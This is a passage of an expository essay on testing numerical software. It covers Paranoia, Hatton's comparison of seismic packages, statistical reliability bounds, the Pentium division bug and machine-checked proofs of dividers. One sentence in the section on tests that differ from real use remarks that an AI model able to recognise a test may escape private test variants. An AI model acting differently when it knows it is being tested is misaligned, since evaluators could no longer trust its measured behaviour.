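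A program can satisfy a mathematical identity and still return wrong answers. For example, a program that treats radians as degrees returns 0.01745 for sin 1 and 0.99985 for cos 1. Both values are badly wrong, but their squares still add up to 1, as they would for any other input. Checking that sin(x + π/2) = cos x would expose the mistake.

Testing the identity sin² x + cos² x = 1 can also miss a large error in one term when that term is small. On a four-digit decimal machine, sin 0.01 rounds to 0.01 and cos 0.01 to 1.000. If the program returned 0.02 for the sine, twice the correct value, the test would still pass, because the squares would add up to 1.0004, which rounds to 1.000.

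William Cody and William Waite chose their relations more carefully in *Software Manual for the Elementary Functions* (1980), which included test programs for square roots, logarithms, exponentials and trigonometric functions. At the time, as Kahan told Woehr, every compiler had its own mathematical library, often badly written. Cody and Waite's test for sines draws random values of x and compares sin x with

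3 sin(x/3) − 4 sin³(x/3)

The program tests a sine routine by using it to compute both sin(x) and 3 sin(x/3) − 4 sin³(x/3), which are equal in exact arithmetic. It first adjusts each x slightly so that the machine can store both x and x/3 exactly. Otherwise, rounding x/3 would introduce an error unrelated to the sine routine. The program then reports the largest and the typical disagreement as a number of lost digits.

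Checking a library against a trigonometric identity can show that it loses several digits in some range, which was the usual problem in 1980. The check can't reliably detect errors in the last digit, because calculating the right-hand side of the identity involves several roundings. It would also miss a mix-up of radians and degrees, since the identity holds for angles in any unit.

### Paranoia

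Kahan's Paranoia tests a machine's basic arithmetic. He wrote it in BASIC in 1983, and others translated it so that it could run almost anywhere. The program grades problems as flaws, defects, serious defects or failures, according to *A C version of Kahan's Floating Point Test "Paranoia"* (Sumner and Gay, 1985). A missing guard digit is a serious defect, and 2 + 2 = 5 would be a failure.

Paranoia assumes very little about the machine. It first checks facts such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 9 × 3 = 27, then works out the base of the number system by experiment. It doubles a number W until (W + 1) − W no longer equals 1. On a four-digit decimal machine, this happens when W reaches 16,384, which the machine stores as 16,380. Adding 1 gives 16,381, which rounds back to 16,380. The program then tries adding 1, 2, 4 and so on to this W until the result differs from W. Adding 4 still gives 16,380, but adding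 8 gives 16,388, which rounds to 16,390. Subtracting W from this result gives 10, which is the base.

Having found the base and precision, Paranoia concentrates on awkward inputs, such as the numbers just above and below 1 and those at the limits of the machine's range. McCalpin (1988), in *IRIS 3000 floating-point*, posted the results for a Silicon Graphics workstation running in single precision. Ordinary addition and multiplication seemed to round correctly, but the program found one failure, one serious defect, two defects and three flaws. Some of them were startling:

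| Calculation | Correct result | Workstation's result |
|---|---|---|
| x/x for x = 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1 | 0 |
| 2⁻²⁵⁰ | 0, or a number too small to matter | −64.0004 |
| 1/0 | Infinity or an error signal | 0 |

Random numbers of ordinary size would have revealed none of these. By contrast, in *Paranoia says i386 floating point support is (mostly) excellent*, Kohl (1994) ran the program on a system for Intel's 386 family, and it reported no failures, defects or flaws.

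A report of no errors covers only the cases the program tried. For example, Paranoia checks that xy equals yx on 20 random pairs, although single precision has more than 10¹⁹ possible pairs. Good testers therefore choose cases based on what they know of how the machine calculates. Kahan also wrote a program for testing division that picks inputs at and near the boundaries where a common method switches from one quotient digit to another. *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) describes this program as one way to catch the Pentium's fault directly. It also quotes the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt, who explains that ordinary testing is likely to miss such a fault because people don't write tests for a case they believe can never occur.

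### Nine programs and one oil survey

Large scientific programs usually have no reference answers, but a tester can compare several programs written for the same task. Companies looking for oil and gas set off sound waves at sea, record the echoes and use software to turn them into a picture of the rock below. This software was unusually well suited to comparison because the companies were rivals and had written their programs separately, though much of the software followed the same published mathematics.

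Les Hatton and Andy Roberts gave the same recordings to nine commercial packages, all in Fortran and typically about 750,000 lines long. A 46-page document fixed the order of processing and the value of every setting. The main sequence had 14 steps, all with published algorithms, and the two men compared the outputs after each one. Hatton (1997), in *The T-Experiments*, reports how the packages drifted apart:

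| Stage | Spread between packages |
|---|---|
| After reading and reformatting the data | 0.001% |
| Step 4 | About 8% |
| Steps 6 to 10 | About 30–100% |
| After a step that compresses the data | About 20% |
| Step 14, where a geologist inspects the picture | About 100% |

The packages' results agreed to about six figures at the start and only one by the end. The packages disagreed two to seven times as much on steps that used proprietary, less precisely specified algorithms as on steps that used published ones.

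Geologists needed data accurate to two or three significant figures for some of their deductions. Hatton showed the nine final pictures to experienced geologists, who confirmed that the pictures could support different conclusions about where the oil or gas was. A company relying on the wrong picture might drill a $20 million well in the wrong place.

Rounding can't explain much of this, since an earlier project had run one seismic package on different machines with different compilers, and the results agreed to four figures. Some of the causes were programming mistakes. Many outputs were shifted by one or two time samples, the typical result of starting a count at 0 instead of 1. Hatton and Roberts corrected these shifts before measuring the spread, so the table understates the disagreement. They also reported several other discrepancies to the developers, who found a fault each time and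 removed the discrepancy by fixing it.

Hatton blames software faults for the whole disagreement. They probably do explain much of it, but the developers traced the causes of only a few discrepancies, and even a published algorithm can leave small choices to the programmer. Some of the steps also involved ill-conditioned equations, which could have greatly magnified a small mistake from an earlier step.

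No single package was to blame, because the one furthest from the rest changed from step to step. The differences also followed the patterns in the data rather than looking random, which made them more likely to mislead a geologist. Hatton's *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method* adds that every corrected fault brought the packages' results closer together, but nobody could say whether they were converging on the truth. Even drilling wouldn't settle that question, because it disturbs the rock.

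A later comparison suggests that the problem isn't confined to old Fortran. *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (Wilson, 2021) describes a 2019 project in which developers processed the same sonar recordings of the seabed. The results of packages for this work often differ by more than 5 decibels, a factor of about three in signal strength. The project found large differences as early as the first stage, after the software had read the raw data. Some came from different scientific assumptions and others from different methods of calculation.

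### What clean tests can prove

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester runs N random tests. The probability that all of them pass is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

If a program's failure rate is about 3/N, the chance that it passes N independent tests is about 5%. If N such tests all pass, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N.

The 27 student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment each passed 200 screening tests, which showed only that a program's failure rate was probably below 1.5%. Six of them then passed a million more, which lowers the bound to 3 in a million. Intel estimated that the faulty Pentium would get one in nine billion random divisions wrong. Showing that a failure rate is probably below that level takes about 27 billion tests without a failure, or seven and a half hours at a million tests a second, provided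 that there is a reliable way to check every answer.

If a test fails and the programmer fixes the fault, the count starts again, because the corrected program is a different one and the repair may have introduced a new mistake.

Testing would take far too long to establish the reliability of software on which lives depend, such as an airliner's, even with many copies running at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider an aircraft control system whose probability of failure during a 10-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. At that failure rate, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for a single failure, and such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

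One possible shortcut is to measure how fast a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove its faults, then extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% to 0.08% of inputs over six stages of correction. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 corrections. But each fault causes failures less often than the one before, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

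Hatton cites a study by Edward Adams of several IBM products, in which about a third of the faults took more than 5,000 years of running time to cause their first failure. The calendar time was much shorter because many customers ran the products at once. A test laboratory has little chance of finding faults this rare.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for a system that receives one input a day and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, which would need only about 1.3 years of testing. Aircraft controls typically process ten or more inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to them. For these systems, the two men saw only the unattractive choices of accepting a lower standard of reliability or no longer trying to prove the standard by experiment. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that people can claim only relatively modest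 reliability on scientific grounds.

### Tests that differ from real use

The 3/N rule also requires test inputs to follow the same distribution as inputs in real use. Suppose a square-root program gives a wrong answer for every number below 0.001, and a tester tries 10,000 numbers spread evenly between 0 and 100. There is a 90% chance that none is below 0.001, in which case the rule puts the failure rate below 0.03%. But a scientist who uses the program on data with a tenth of the values below 0.001 will get wrong answers 10% of the time.

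Testers deliberately break this condition when they test near boundaries. Such tests find more faults per test, but passing them gives no definite measure of how often the program will fail in use, so a thorough tester needs both kinds.

Publishing a test suite weakens it as evidence of a package's accuracy, because developers can then fix whatever errors it exposes. NIST's *STRD Background Information* (2018) cautions that passing every dataset doesn't imply that a package will be right on a user's own data, and that passing the hard datasets doesn't even imply passing the easy ones. Passing still provides "some degree of assurance", because the package has succeeded where some others fail.

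How much assurance a better test score gives depends on what the developer changed to earn it. Replacing the desk-calculator formula for variance helps everyone whose data vary little compared with their average, whereas adding a special case for numbers near 10,000,000 would earn the same score but help almost nobody.

The best-known example of such tuning in numerical computing concerns speed. In 1989 SPEC, which publishes standard benchmarks, included in its benchmark suite a program called matrix300 that spent nearly all its time multiplying matrices. Compiler writers made it several times faster by rearranging its loops, so a computer's overall score could rise sharply while most other programs gained little. SPEC dropped matrix300 from its next suite, in 1992.

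Testers can partly guard against packages tuned to published tests by generating new problems in private. Replacing 10,000,000 with 30,000,000 in the dataset of 1,001 numbers leaves the standard deviation at exactly 0.1, but a package tuned to the published version would fail. This works because a statistics package treats test data like any other data, whereas an AI model that can recognise a test may not.

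## The Pentium division bug

In 1993 Intel released the Pentium, a processor for personal computers whose arithmetic was supposed to follow IEEE 754. It divided some rare pairs of numbers incorrectly, sometimes giving results that were wrong from the fifth significant digit on. This was a design fault, so every Pentium made the same mistakes. Intel's tests before release missed it, and the public learned of it only because a mathematician compared his results from different machines.

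### Long division with negative digits

Each step of ordinary long division produces one digit of the quotient. You choose exactly the right digit, subtract that many times the divisor from the remainder, and multiply what is left by 10. Intel's previous processor, the 486, did this in binary and produced one bit per step. The Pentium worked in base 4 and produced two bits per step, so it needed half as many steps. It used SRT division, named after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who invented it independently in the late 1950s.

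SRT division in base 4 uses the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 instead of 0 to 3. Multiplying by 2 in binary only shifts the number by one place, whereas multiplying by 3 takes an extra addition. If p is the remainder, d the divisor and q the chosen digit, each step replaces p with

4(p − qd)

The quotient is the first digit, plus a quarter of the second, plus a sixteenth of the third, and so on.

Base 4 needs only four digits, so having a fifth sometimes gives the chip two valid choices. Suppose p/d is 1.5. If the chip chooses 1, the next ratio is 4(1.5 − 1) = 2, the next digit is 2, and the quotient is 1 + 2/4 = 1.5. If it chooses 2, the next ratio is 4(1.5 − 2) = −2, the next digit is −2, and the quotient is 2 − 2/4 = 1.5.

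A quotient that starts with 0 can never reach 1.5, because even if every later digit is 2, those digits add only 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3. In general, a digit is valid only if p/d lies within 2/3 of it. The largest ratio the method can handle is therefore 2 + 2/3 = 8/3, and a valid digit always keeps the next ratio within that limit. SRT division can work with either of two valid digits, but it never recovers from an invalid one. Edelman warns that many people wrongly think it can correct any mistake.

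Because the valid ranges overlap, the chip could choose each digit from rough values of the remainder p and the divisor d. It looked the digit up in a table, using seven bits of p and the first four bits of d after the leading 1. The table had 2¹¹ = 2,048 cells, of which 1,066 were in use, according to *The Truth Behind the Pentium Bug* (Halfhill, 1995). The other cells, which no division was supposed to reach, contained 0.

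### Five zeros that should have been twos

At the upper edge of the table, p/d is close to 8/3, so 2 is the only valid digit. Five cells there contained 0 instead, although some divisions could reach them.

In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (2005) works through a limiting case with a divisor of 18/16 and a remainder of 3, so that the remainder is exactly 8/3 of the divisor. This pair just misses the faulty cell, but some pairs arbitrarily close to it fall inside.

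| Step | With the correct digit | With the faulty digit |
|---|---|---|
| First | Digit 2: 3 − 2 × 18/16 = 3/4, times 4 is 3 | Digit 0: 3 times 4 is 12, which the chip reads as −4 |
| Second | Digit 2: the remainder is 3 again | Digit 0: −4 times 4 is −16, which the chip reads as 0 |
| Later | Digit 2 every time | Digit 0 every time |
| Total | 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3 | 0 |

The chip misreads 12 because it can only hold remainders from −8 to 8. Larger numbers wrap around, like a car's odometer, so 12 becomes 12 − 16 = −4. That is below −3, the lowest valid remainder for this divisor, so the chip reads another unused cell and gets another 0. The next result, −16, wraps around to 0, and the whole remainder of 3 is lost. Near the other four faulty cells, the remainder wraps around only once, and the loss is 4. With a divisor of 21/16, for example, a remainder of 3.5 becomes 14, which the chip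 reads as −2, the same result it would get from a remainder of −0.5, which is 4 less than 3.5.

Edelman proved that a division cannot reach a faulty cell before its ninth step, so the first eight base-4 digits are always right. The later it happens, the smaller the error. The best-known example, 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, goes wrong as early as possible:

Correct: 1.333820449136241

Faulty Pentium: 1.333739068902038

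The relative error is about 1 in 16,000, roughly a thousand times the largest rounding error in single precision. Multiplying the wrong answer by 3,145,727 gives 4,195,579, which is 256 too small.

The five faulty cells, out of 2,048, rarely caused errors because a division could enter one only from the cell just below it, and only after an unusual sequence of additions. To save time, the chip did not finish carrying at each step. In decimal, it would store 499 + 222 as 611 and 110 and add them later. To look up a digit, it added only the leading bits of the two numbers, and ignoring the rest could make the remainder seem one cell lower than it was. A division could reach a faulty cell only if the ignored bits had a particular pattern, which could arise only if the fifth to tenth binary places of the divisor were all ones. About one in 200 random divisors has those six ones and falls in an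 affected column, and even then most dividends cause no error.

### A script error or a wrong line

In a white paper published in November 1994, Intel said that engineers had calculated the table correctly but that a script that copied it into the chip's circuitry had left out a few entries. Halfhill adds that nobody checked the copy. Some programmers found Intel's explanation reassuring. Mike Schmit, who had written a book about programming the Pentium, told the magazine Dr. Dobb's that the bug "wasn't a conceptual design error" and had not changed his confidence in Intel's engineers.

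In *Intel's $475 million error*, Shirriff (2024) reached a different conclusion by reading the table from the chip itself. He removed the metal layers, traced the transistors under a microscope and worked out what each cell contained. He found 16 missing entries, one at the top of each column. Eleven cause no errors because arbitrary choices elsewhere in the table happen to keep remainders from reaching them.

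A lookup can land one cell too low, so the designers had to lower some boundaries between digits by the height of a cell, 1/8. They should have left the top boundary where it was, because a lookup can also land in the right cell, which then needs a 2. Shirriff concludes that Intel lowered the top boundary too, a mistake that matches the missing cells. Pratt had already suspected this without seeing inside the chip.

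Shirriff's account is more convincing than Intel's, because a copying error would be unlikely to omit exactly the cells that a wrong formula would. He suspects that the "script" was the program that generated the table, which would make the bug a conceptual error.

Robert Colwell, an architect of Intel's next processor, gave a third account in a book. He wrote that managers had asked for a smaller circuit shortly before release, and that engineers had shrunk the table, relying on a faulty proof. Shirriff doubts this because Colwell believed that the Pentium had inherited its table from the 486, which had no such table, and because the faulty circuit still had eight empty rows that engineers could have removed to save space.

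Intel repaired the chip by filling every unused cell of the table with 2. This also simplified the circuit, which could store a large rectangular block of equal cells in a single row but had needed many rows for the jagged border between the twos and the zeros. The number of rows in use fell from 112 to 74, although newspapers reported that Intel had added transistors. The new table also works even if its designers are wrong about which cells at the edge a division can reach.

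### Five months of suspects

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. He divided the work among several computers, including a Pentium from March 1994. *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) describes how he checked the results. His program also counted the primes, so that he could compare the totals with published ones. It calculated each reciprocal twice, once with the chip's floating-point hardware and once with software that did high-precision arithmetic on large whole numbers.

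On 13 June, his count of the primes below 2 × 10¹³ disagreed with the published value. He searched his 3,000 lines of code and found that his Borland compiler produced faulty instructions at some settings. He thought this explained the wrong count, but later concluded that the error had probably come from the chip's remainder instructions, which use the same divider.

Thomas Nicely began running a revised program on 10 September 1994. On 4 October, he noticed that the Pentium and a 486 gave different sums of reciprocals for the first trillion whole numbers. He repeatedly halved the range and traced the difference to the twin primes 824,633,702,441 and 824,633,702,443. The Pentium's reciprocal of the first was correct to only nine digits.

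The high-precision software had given him no clear warning. It used floating-point arithmetic in a few places, so it got these reciprocals slightly wrong too, and the two sums differed by less than he expected from rounding. A comparison with a different model of processor exposed the fault.

Nicely still had to show that the chip was to blame:

| Suspect | What he did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Turned off its optimisations, then repeated the division in another language and in a spreadsheet | Error remained |
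| Motherboard | Tried a colleague's Pentium with a different make of motherboard | Error remained |
| PCI bus, which links the processor to other parts | Tried a 486 that had one | No error |
| Floating-point unit | Switched it off | Error disappeared |
| A fault in only a few machines | Tried a third Pentium, on display in an office-supply shop | Error remained |

An early test misled him because the error persisted when he thought he had switched off the floating-point unit. He had probably not switched it off properly.

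He called Intel on 24 October. After six days without a useful answer, he emailed about a dozen people and magazines, asking them to try the division on their own machines. Within days, people were discussing it in online forums.

### Reconstructing the divider from wrong answers

Andreas Kaiser, a reader of one of these forums, had a Pentium calculate the reciprocals of about 25 billion random numbers in a day and posted the 23 numbers whose reciprocals it got wrong. The list interested Tim Coe, a chip designer at Vitesse Semiconductor who had worked on floating-point circuits but did not own a Pentium.

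In *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*, Coe explains how he deduced the chip's method of division. Of the 23 numbers, 21 were slightly less than 3 times a power of 2. The amounts by which they fell short followed a pattern that repeated at different powers of 4, as it would if the chip multiplied its remainder by 4 at each step. The chip therefore had to be working in base 4. The errors were rare, which suggested that it was also postponing its carries, because Coe knew that such circuits build up long runs of ones only after a very specific sequence of steps.

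Coe then wrote a program that imitated the divider. All the known failures were reciprocals, but he saw that a different dividend could trigger the fault earlier and cause a larger error. Using his model, he arrived at 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, drove to a computer shop, tried the division on a Pentium, and found the predicted error. From the model, he also expected two more groups of divisors to fail, although nobody had reported any such failures. On a second visit to the shop, he found that divisors from both groups failed, while divisions he had chosen halfway between predicted failures came out right.

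Coe had used the Windows calculator program, which had a known fault in displaying results such as 2.01 − 2. In the online discussion *Glaring FDIV bug in Pentium!* (Winter, Gutmann and colleagues, 1994), some people argued that this fault explained his results. Coe replied that the calculator would have to make exactly the errors that his model of the hardware predicted. This was a strong answer, since errors caused by a software fault would be unlikely to match a model of base-4 division.

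### Once in 27,000 years or every 24 days

Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter an error once every 27,000 years, while IBM estimated once every 24 days. The two companies broadly agreed on which divisions failed but made different assumptions about what numbers people divide and how often.

Intel assumed that every pattern of bits was equally likely, in which case about one division in nine billion fails. It also assumed 1,000 divisions a day. (At that rate, nine billion divisions take about 25,000 years, a little less than Intel's figure.)

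IBM Research (1994) objected that the numbers in spreadsheets are not random. The dangerous divisors lie just below 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27, or any of these multiplied by a power of 2, and rounding often produces such numbers. For example, 4.1 − 1.1 comes out as 2.9999999999999996. In experiments with short decimal numbers such as prices, IBM found that between 1 in 250 and 1 in 3,000 results were dangerous divisors. It used a rate of 1 in 1,000 and estimated that 1 in 100,000 dividends would cause an error with such a divisor, so that one division in 100 million would fail. It also assumed 15 minutes of continuous calculation a day, or 4.2 million divisions.

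Combining each company's error rate with the other's number of divisions shows which assumption matters more:

| Error rate | 1,000 divisions a day (Intel) | 4.2 million divisions a day (IBM) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9 billion (Intel) | 25,000 years | 6 years |
| 1 in 100 million (IBM) | 270 years | 24 days |

IBM estimated far more frequent errors than Intel did, mainly because it assumed 4,200 times as many divisions. Its argument about rounded numbers raised the error rate by a factor of 90. In *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, Gwennap disputed the number of divisions. He argued that recalculating a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions, and a division that was right the first time will be right again. A user would need millions of different numbers every day to reach IBM's figure. Gwennap also pointed out that IBM sold a competing processor. His criticism seems right for spreadsheets,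 but he thought some engineering programs might do 100 million divisions a day. Even at Intel's error rate, such a program would produce a wrong result about every three months.

Pratt tried other assumptions. In one experiment, he started with a database containing only the number 1, then added, subtracted, multiplied and divided its contents at random. Twelve of the first 50 million or so divisions failed, or about one in 4 million. The errors also spread. Much later, two old errors led to about 1,700 more wrong results within a short time, though no new division failed.

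He got his highest error rate with what he called "bruised integers", which are whole numbers from 1 to 100 minus a millionth. When he divided one by another, about 1 result in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million. For example, the faulty Pentium returned 0.333329 for 4.999999 ÷ 14.999999, which should be 0.33333329.

Shirriff considers both IBM's and Pratt's examples contrived, and argues that people whose numbers are already slightly wrong cannot complain about a little more error. Pratt's example partly rebuts this argument, because the chip's error is about 100 times as large as the effect of the missing millionths. But the rate of 1 in 400 applies only to a program that divides nothing but such numbers. In Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*, Pratt said that Intel had assumed random data, while he and IBM had assumed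 random programs.

Evidence from actual use favours Intel. Nicely points out that roughly a million people had used Pentiums for over a year without noticing the fault. If each had met an error every 24 days, there would have been about 40,000 errors a day. Gwennap says that over 80% of errors fell beyond the sixth digit, but that would still leave up to 8,000 a day in the first six. Nicely's workplace also kept two faulty machines in public use for five years and offered a reward to anyone who found an error that was not contrived, but nobody collected it. Wolfram Research's *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018) reports that the company never saw the error occur naturally in its large set of tests for Mathematica, its mathematics program.

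None of this gives a precise error rate, because the chip gave no warning when it was wrong and few people check the seventh digit of a result. Intel examined 510 spreadsheets and said they confirmed its estimate, but all of them came from its own departments. Halfhill thought only an independent study of many companies' spreadsheets could settle the question, and that by the time anyone finished one, it would interest only historians and lawyers.

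### Intel's response

Intel had known about the fault since May or June 1994, when its engineers found it while testing a similar divider for the next processor. The company considered the problem trivial ("This doesn't even qualify as an errata") and corrected it in a later version of the chip. It did not tell customers or ask its support desk to watch for reports.

After the trade press broke the story on 7 November, Intel offered replacement chips only to people who could show they needed the accuracy. Callers who did a lot of floating-point work could get one by leaving a $400 deposit, and Intel tried to talk other callers out of a replacement. On 12 December, IBM stopped shipping computers with Pentiums. About a week later, Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, and in January 1995 it announced a charge of $475 million. Gwennap had expected the restricted programme to cost less than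 $10 million.

Microprocessor Report's *Intel's Handling of Bug Is Real Problem* argued that users might have believed Intel's analysis if the company had reported the fault promptly. By December, Intel had an obvious interest in making the fault seem minor. Ken Shoemaker, a Pentium engineer, suggested that people were also angry because anyone could type Coe's division into a spreadsheet and see the wrong answer, which made it hard to convince owners that they would never encounter one.

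Nicely himself thought the full replacement was good public relations but a waste of money, since probably fewer than 1% of users would be affected. He also worried that if manufacturers had to replace every flawed chip, they would have more reason to keep flaws secret.

Terje Mathisen, a programmer in Norway, and Cleve Moler, a co-founder of the software company MathWorks, developed a way to get correct answers from faulty chips. Moler first planned to calculate the residual after each division and redo the division if the residual was too large, but he and Mathisen found it simpler to avoid the divisors that could trigger the bug. The computer scientists Manuel Blum and Hal Wasserman later proposed building checks like Moler's residual test into hardware and software generally.

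Their program examined the bits of the divisor before each division. If it found a dangerous pattern, it multiplied the dividend and divisor by 15/16, which leaves the quotient unchanged. In Coe's example, the divisor is 1.4999995 × 2²¹, and multiplying it by 15/16 changes the first factor to about 1.406, well away from any faulty column. Moler's original choice, 3/4, would have given 1.1249996, which is just below 18/16 and dangerous again. *A Tale of Two Numbers* (Moler, 1995) recounts how MathWorks added the method to MATLAB. Estimates of the slowdown ranged from under 5% to about 20%. The method helped only people who got new versions of their software.

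### Pratt's two lessons

Shirriff's findings support Pratt's first lesson, that testers skip cases they think impossible. Anyone who planned tests using the wrong boundary would have seen no reason to try the missing cells. The Pentium had a circuit that compared a checksum of the whole table with an expected value. This could detect a broken transistor but not the missing cells, because the expected value came from the same faulty design.

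Random tests do not depend on the designers' beliefs, and they were practical for the Pentium once real chips existed. At the speed Pratt gives, a chip could do the 27 billion divisions required by the 3/N rule in less than four hours, not counting the time to check the answers. Kaiser's one-day run found 23 failures.

Shirriff thinks the bug did very little practical harm and that replacing the chips brought "minimal gain" for a huge expense. That is probably true, but it does not count against Pratt's first lesson, because the fault's rarity explains both why it did little harm and why Intel missed it. Shirriff estimates that without the lucky choices elsewhere in the table, about one division in 1,000 might have failed, and Intel would surely have noticed. The people most at risk were those whose numbers cluster just below 3 or 9, because random tests seldom produce such numbers.

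Pratt's second lesson was that checking a proof by hand has "negative value", because people who feel reassured by it see less need for a machine-checked proof. The Pentium bug provides little evidence for this. Pratt does not identify a proof that misled Intel. Only Colwell's account mentions one, and Shirriff gives good reasons to doubt that account.

Hand proof worked well for the Pentium workaround. Coe had concluded from his experiments that a dangerous divisor needs eight ones in a row, and the team first planned to test for that pattern. The team then decided that experiments were not enough. Coe and Peter Tang, a mathematician, proved by hand that the divisor needs six ones, and Coe later found a division that fails with a zero in the seventh place, which the original test would have missed. Edelman afterwards proved the same result in a different way. Pratt's preference for machine-checked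 proofs was also sound, and chip makers began using such proofs for later dividers.

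## Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs in a formal language. To prove a divider correct, an engineer writes a formal specification of what it should return for every input, describes the design in the same language, and proves that the design meets the specification. A small program inside the assistant, the proof kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule.

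The steps are tiny. Write S(n) for the number after n, so that 1 is S(0), 2 is S(1), and so on. Addition has two rules, n + 0 = n and n + S(m) = S(n + m), which give

2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = S(3) = 4

A proof assistant's kernel checks a proof by comparing each step with the rules of logic, which takes no insight. A serious proof may need millions of steps, and other parts of the assistant search for most of them. Mistakes in those parts do little harm, because the kernel should reject any step that breaks a rule. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a person, a search program or an AI found the proof.

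### What it means to divide correctly

Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann (1998), in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program*, proved division correct on the K5, a processor that Intel's rival AMD built to compete with the Pentium. For any extended-precision numbers p and d, with d not 0, their theorem is

divide(p, d, mode) = round(p/d, mode)

The left side of the specification is what the chip's division program returns, and the right side is the exact fraction p/d, correctly rounded in the chosen mode. On a four-digit decimal machine, dividing 2 by 3 must give 0.6667 when rounding to nearest and 0.6666 when rounding toward zero. The specification doesn't depend on how the chip divides, so it would apply equally well to the Pentium. No valid proof could show that the faulty Pentium meets it, because the two sides differ for 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727.

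The K5 divides in a different way from the Pentium. It looks up a rough value y for 1/d in a table of 128 entries and improves it twice by replacing y with

y(2 − yd)

If y has a relative error of e, the new value has a relative error of e². Without rounding, an error of 1 in 200 would shrink to 1 in 40,000 and then to 1 in 1.6 billion. Moore and colleagues proved that, even with rounding, the final error is below 2⁻²⁸, or about 1 in 270 million. The program multiplies p by this reciprocal to get the first piece of the quotient, subtracts that piece times d from p, and repeats with the remainder until it has four pieces, which it adds up. Each remainder is exact, so the next piece makes up for any error in the previous one.

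The team started from a proof written by hand and expanded it until ACL2, their proof assistant, accepted every step. They also proved that each intermediate result fits in its register. But they assumed that the circuits for adding, multiplying and rounding worked. Their model of the rounding circuit appears on both sides of the theorem, so a mistake in it could go unnoticed. They proved some facts about this model, but not that it follows the IEEE standard. The theorem didn't cover infinities, NaNs and signed zeros, which were tested exhaustively instead.

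Square roots raised an extra difficulty, because ACL2 works with fractions and √2 is not a fraction. The solution is to square everything. If u is one unit in the last place, then r is the square root of x, rounded down, when

r² ≤ x < (r + u)²

On the four-digit machine, 1.414 is right for √2 because 1.414² is below 2 and 1.415² is above it. In *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the AMD K5 Floating-Point*, Russinoff proved a theorem of this kind about the K5, and his analysis led AMD to change the chip's square-root program.

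Several groups soon proved that SRT division, the Pentium's method, works. Most of these proofs covered only the algorithm, not the circuit, so they would have missed the bug if, as Intel said, the mistake lay in copying the table. Russinoff's *A Mechanically Verified Commercial SRT Divider* covered both the algorithm and the circuit design of an AMD divider. Another machine-checked proof, for a later AMD chip, showed that a published paper with similar results was fatally flawed. That flaw is better evidence than the Pentium bug for Pratt's distrust of proofs checked by hand.

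### Intel replaces some of its tests

Intel's Itanium processor had no division circuit. It divided with short programs built on the instruction that calculates ab + c with a single rounding. To divide p by d, the last steps start with an approximate quotient q and an approximate reciprocal y of d, find the remainder r = p − qd, and return q + ry. For 2 ÷ 3 on the four-digit machine, with q = 0.6666 and y = 0.3333, the remainder is 0.0002, and 0.6666 + 0.0002 × 0.3333 rounds to 0.6667, the correct answer. This works only if q and y are accurate enough, and the proof has to show that they are for every p and d.

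John Harrison proved Intel's recommended division programs correct in HOL Light, a proof assistant he had written. He reported in 2000 that the proofs had also improved the underlying theory, which allowed Intel to make some of the programs significantly faster.

Proof took longer to replace testing in Intel's main line of processors. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) date the company's focus on proving its arithmetic circuits correct to the 1994 bug. The first large effort, on the Pentium Pro, was a one-off research project. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes the first design in which Intel relied mainly on proof to check the entire part of the chip that carries out calculations.

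Symbolic simulation runs a simulated circuit on letters instead of zeros and ones. For a circuit that adds two bits a and b, one run gives the formulas "a or b but not both" for the sum and "a and b" for the carry. These formulas cover all four possible inputs, and a program can compare them with the specification. A real circuit that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁴⁸.

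Before a chip is made, tests have to run on a simulation of it, and a simulated Core i7 ran at only two or three clock cycles a second. At one division per cycle, the 27 billion divisions needed for reasonable confidence of catching the Pentium bug would take about 300 years. A large server farm speeds this up, but all of Intel's simulation before manufacture covered no more than a few minutes of a finished chip's running time.

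The proofs covered more than 2,700 low-level instructions and took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people working at a time. A normal testing team would have been about the same size or slightly smaller. Intel still did basic testing, but it dropped the usual random tests aimed at every interesting case. The team could rerun the proofs whenever engineers changed the design, and it reran all of them every week.

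Three faults still reached the manufactured chip, fewer than in any other major part of the design:

- A floating-point store could signal an event incorrectly for negative infinity. The specification had left that behaviour open.
- When two threads sent a setting at the same moment, one of the two values could get lost. Nobody had yet written the proof for that circuit.
- The chip reported the wrong type of error for certain memory accesses. The circuit followed its specification, but the agreed protocol between two parts of the chip was wrong.

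None of these was a mistake in a finished proof. Kaivola and colleagues also turned the assumptions behind their proofs into automatic checks that ran during tests of the whole chip, and many of the assumptions needed refining. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) reports that proof had been standard for this part of virtually all Core processors for two decades.

### Twelve referees and a pile of oranges

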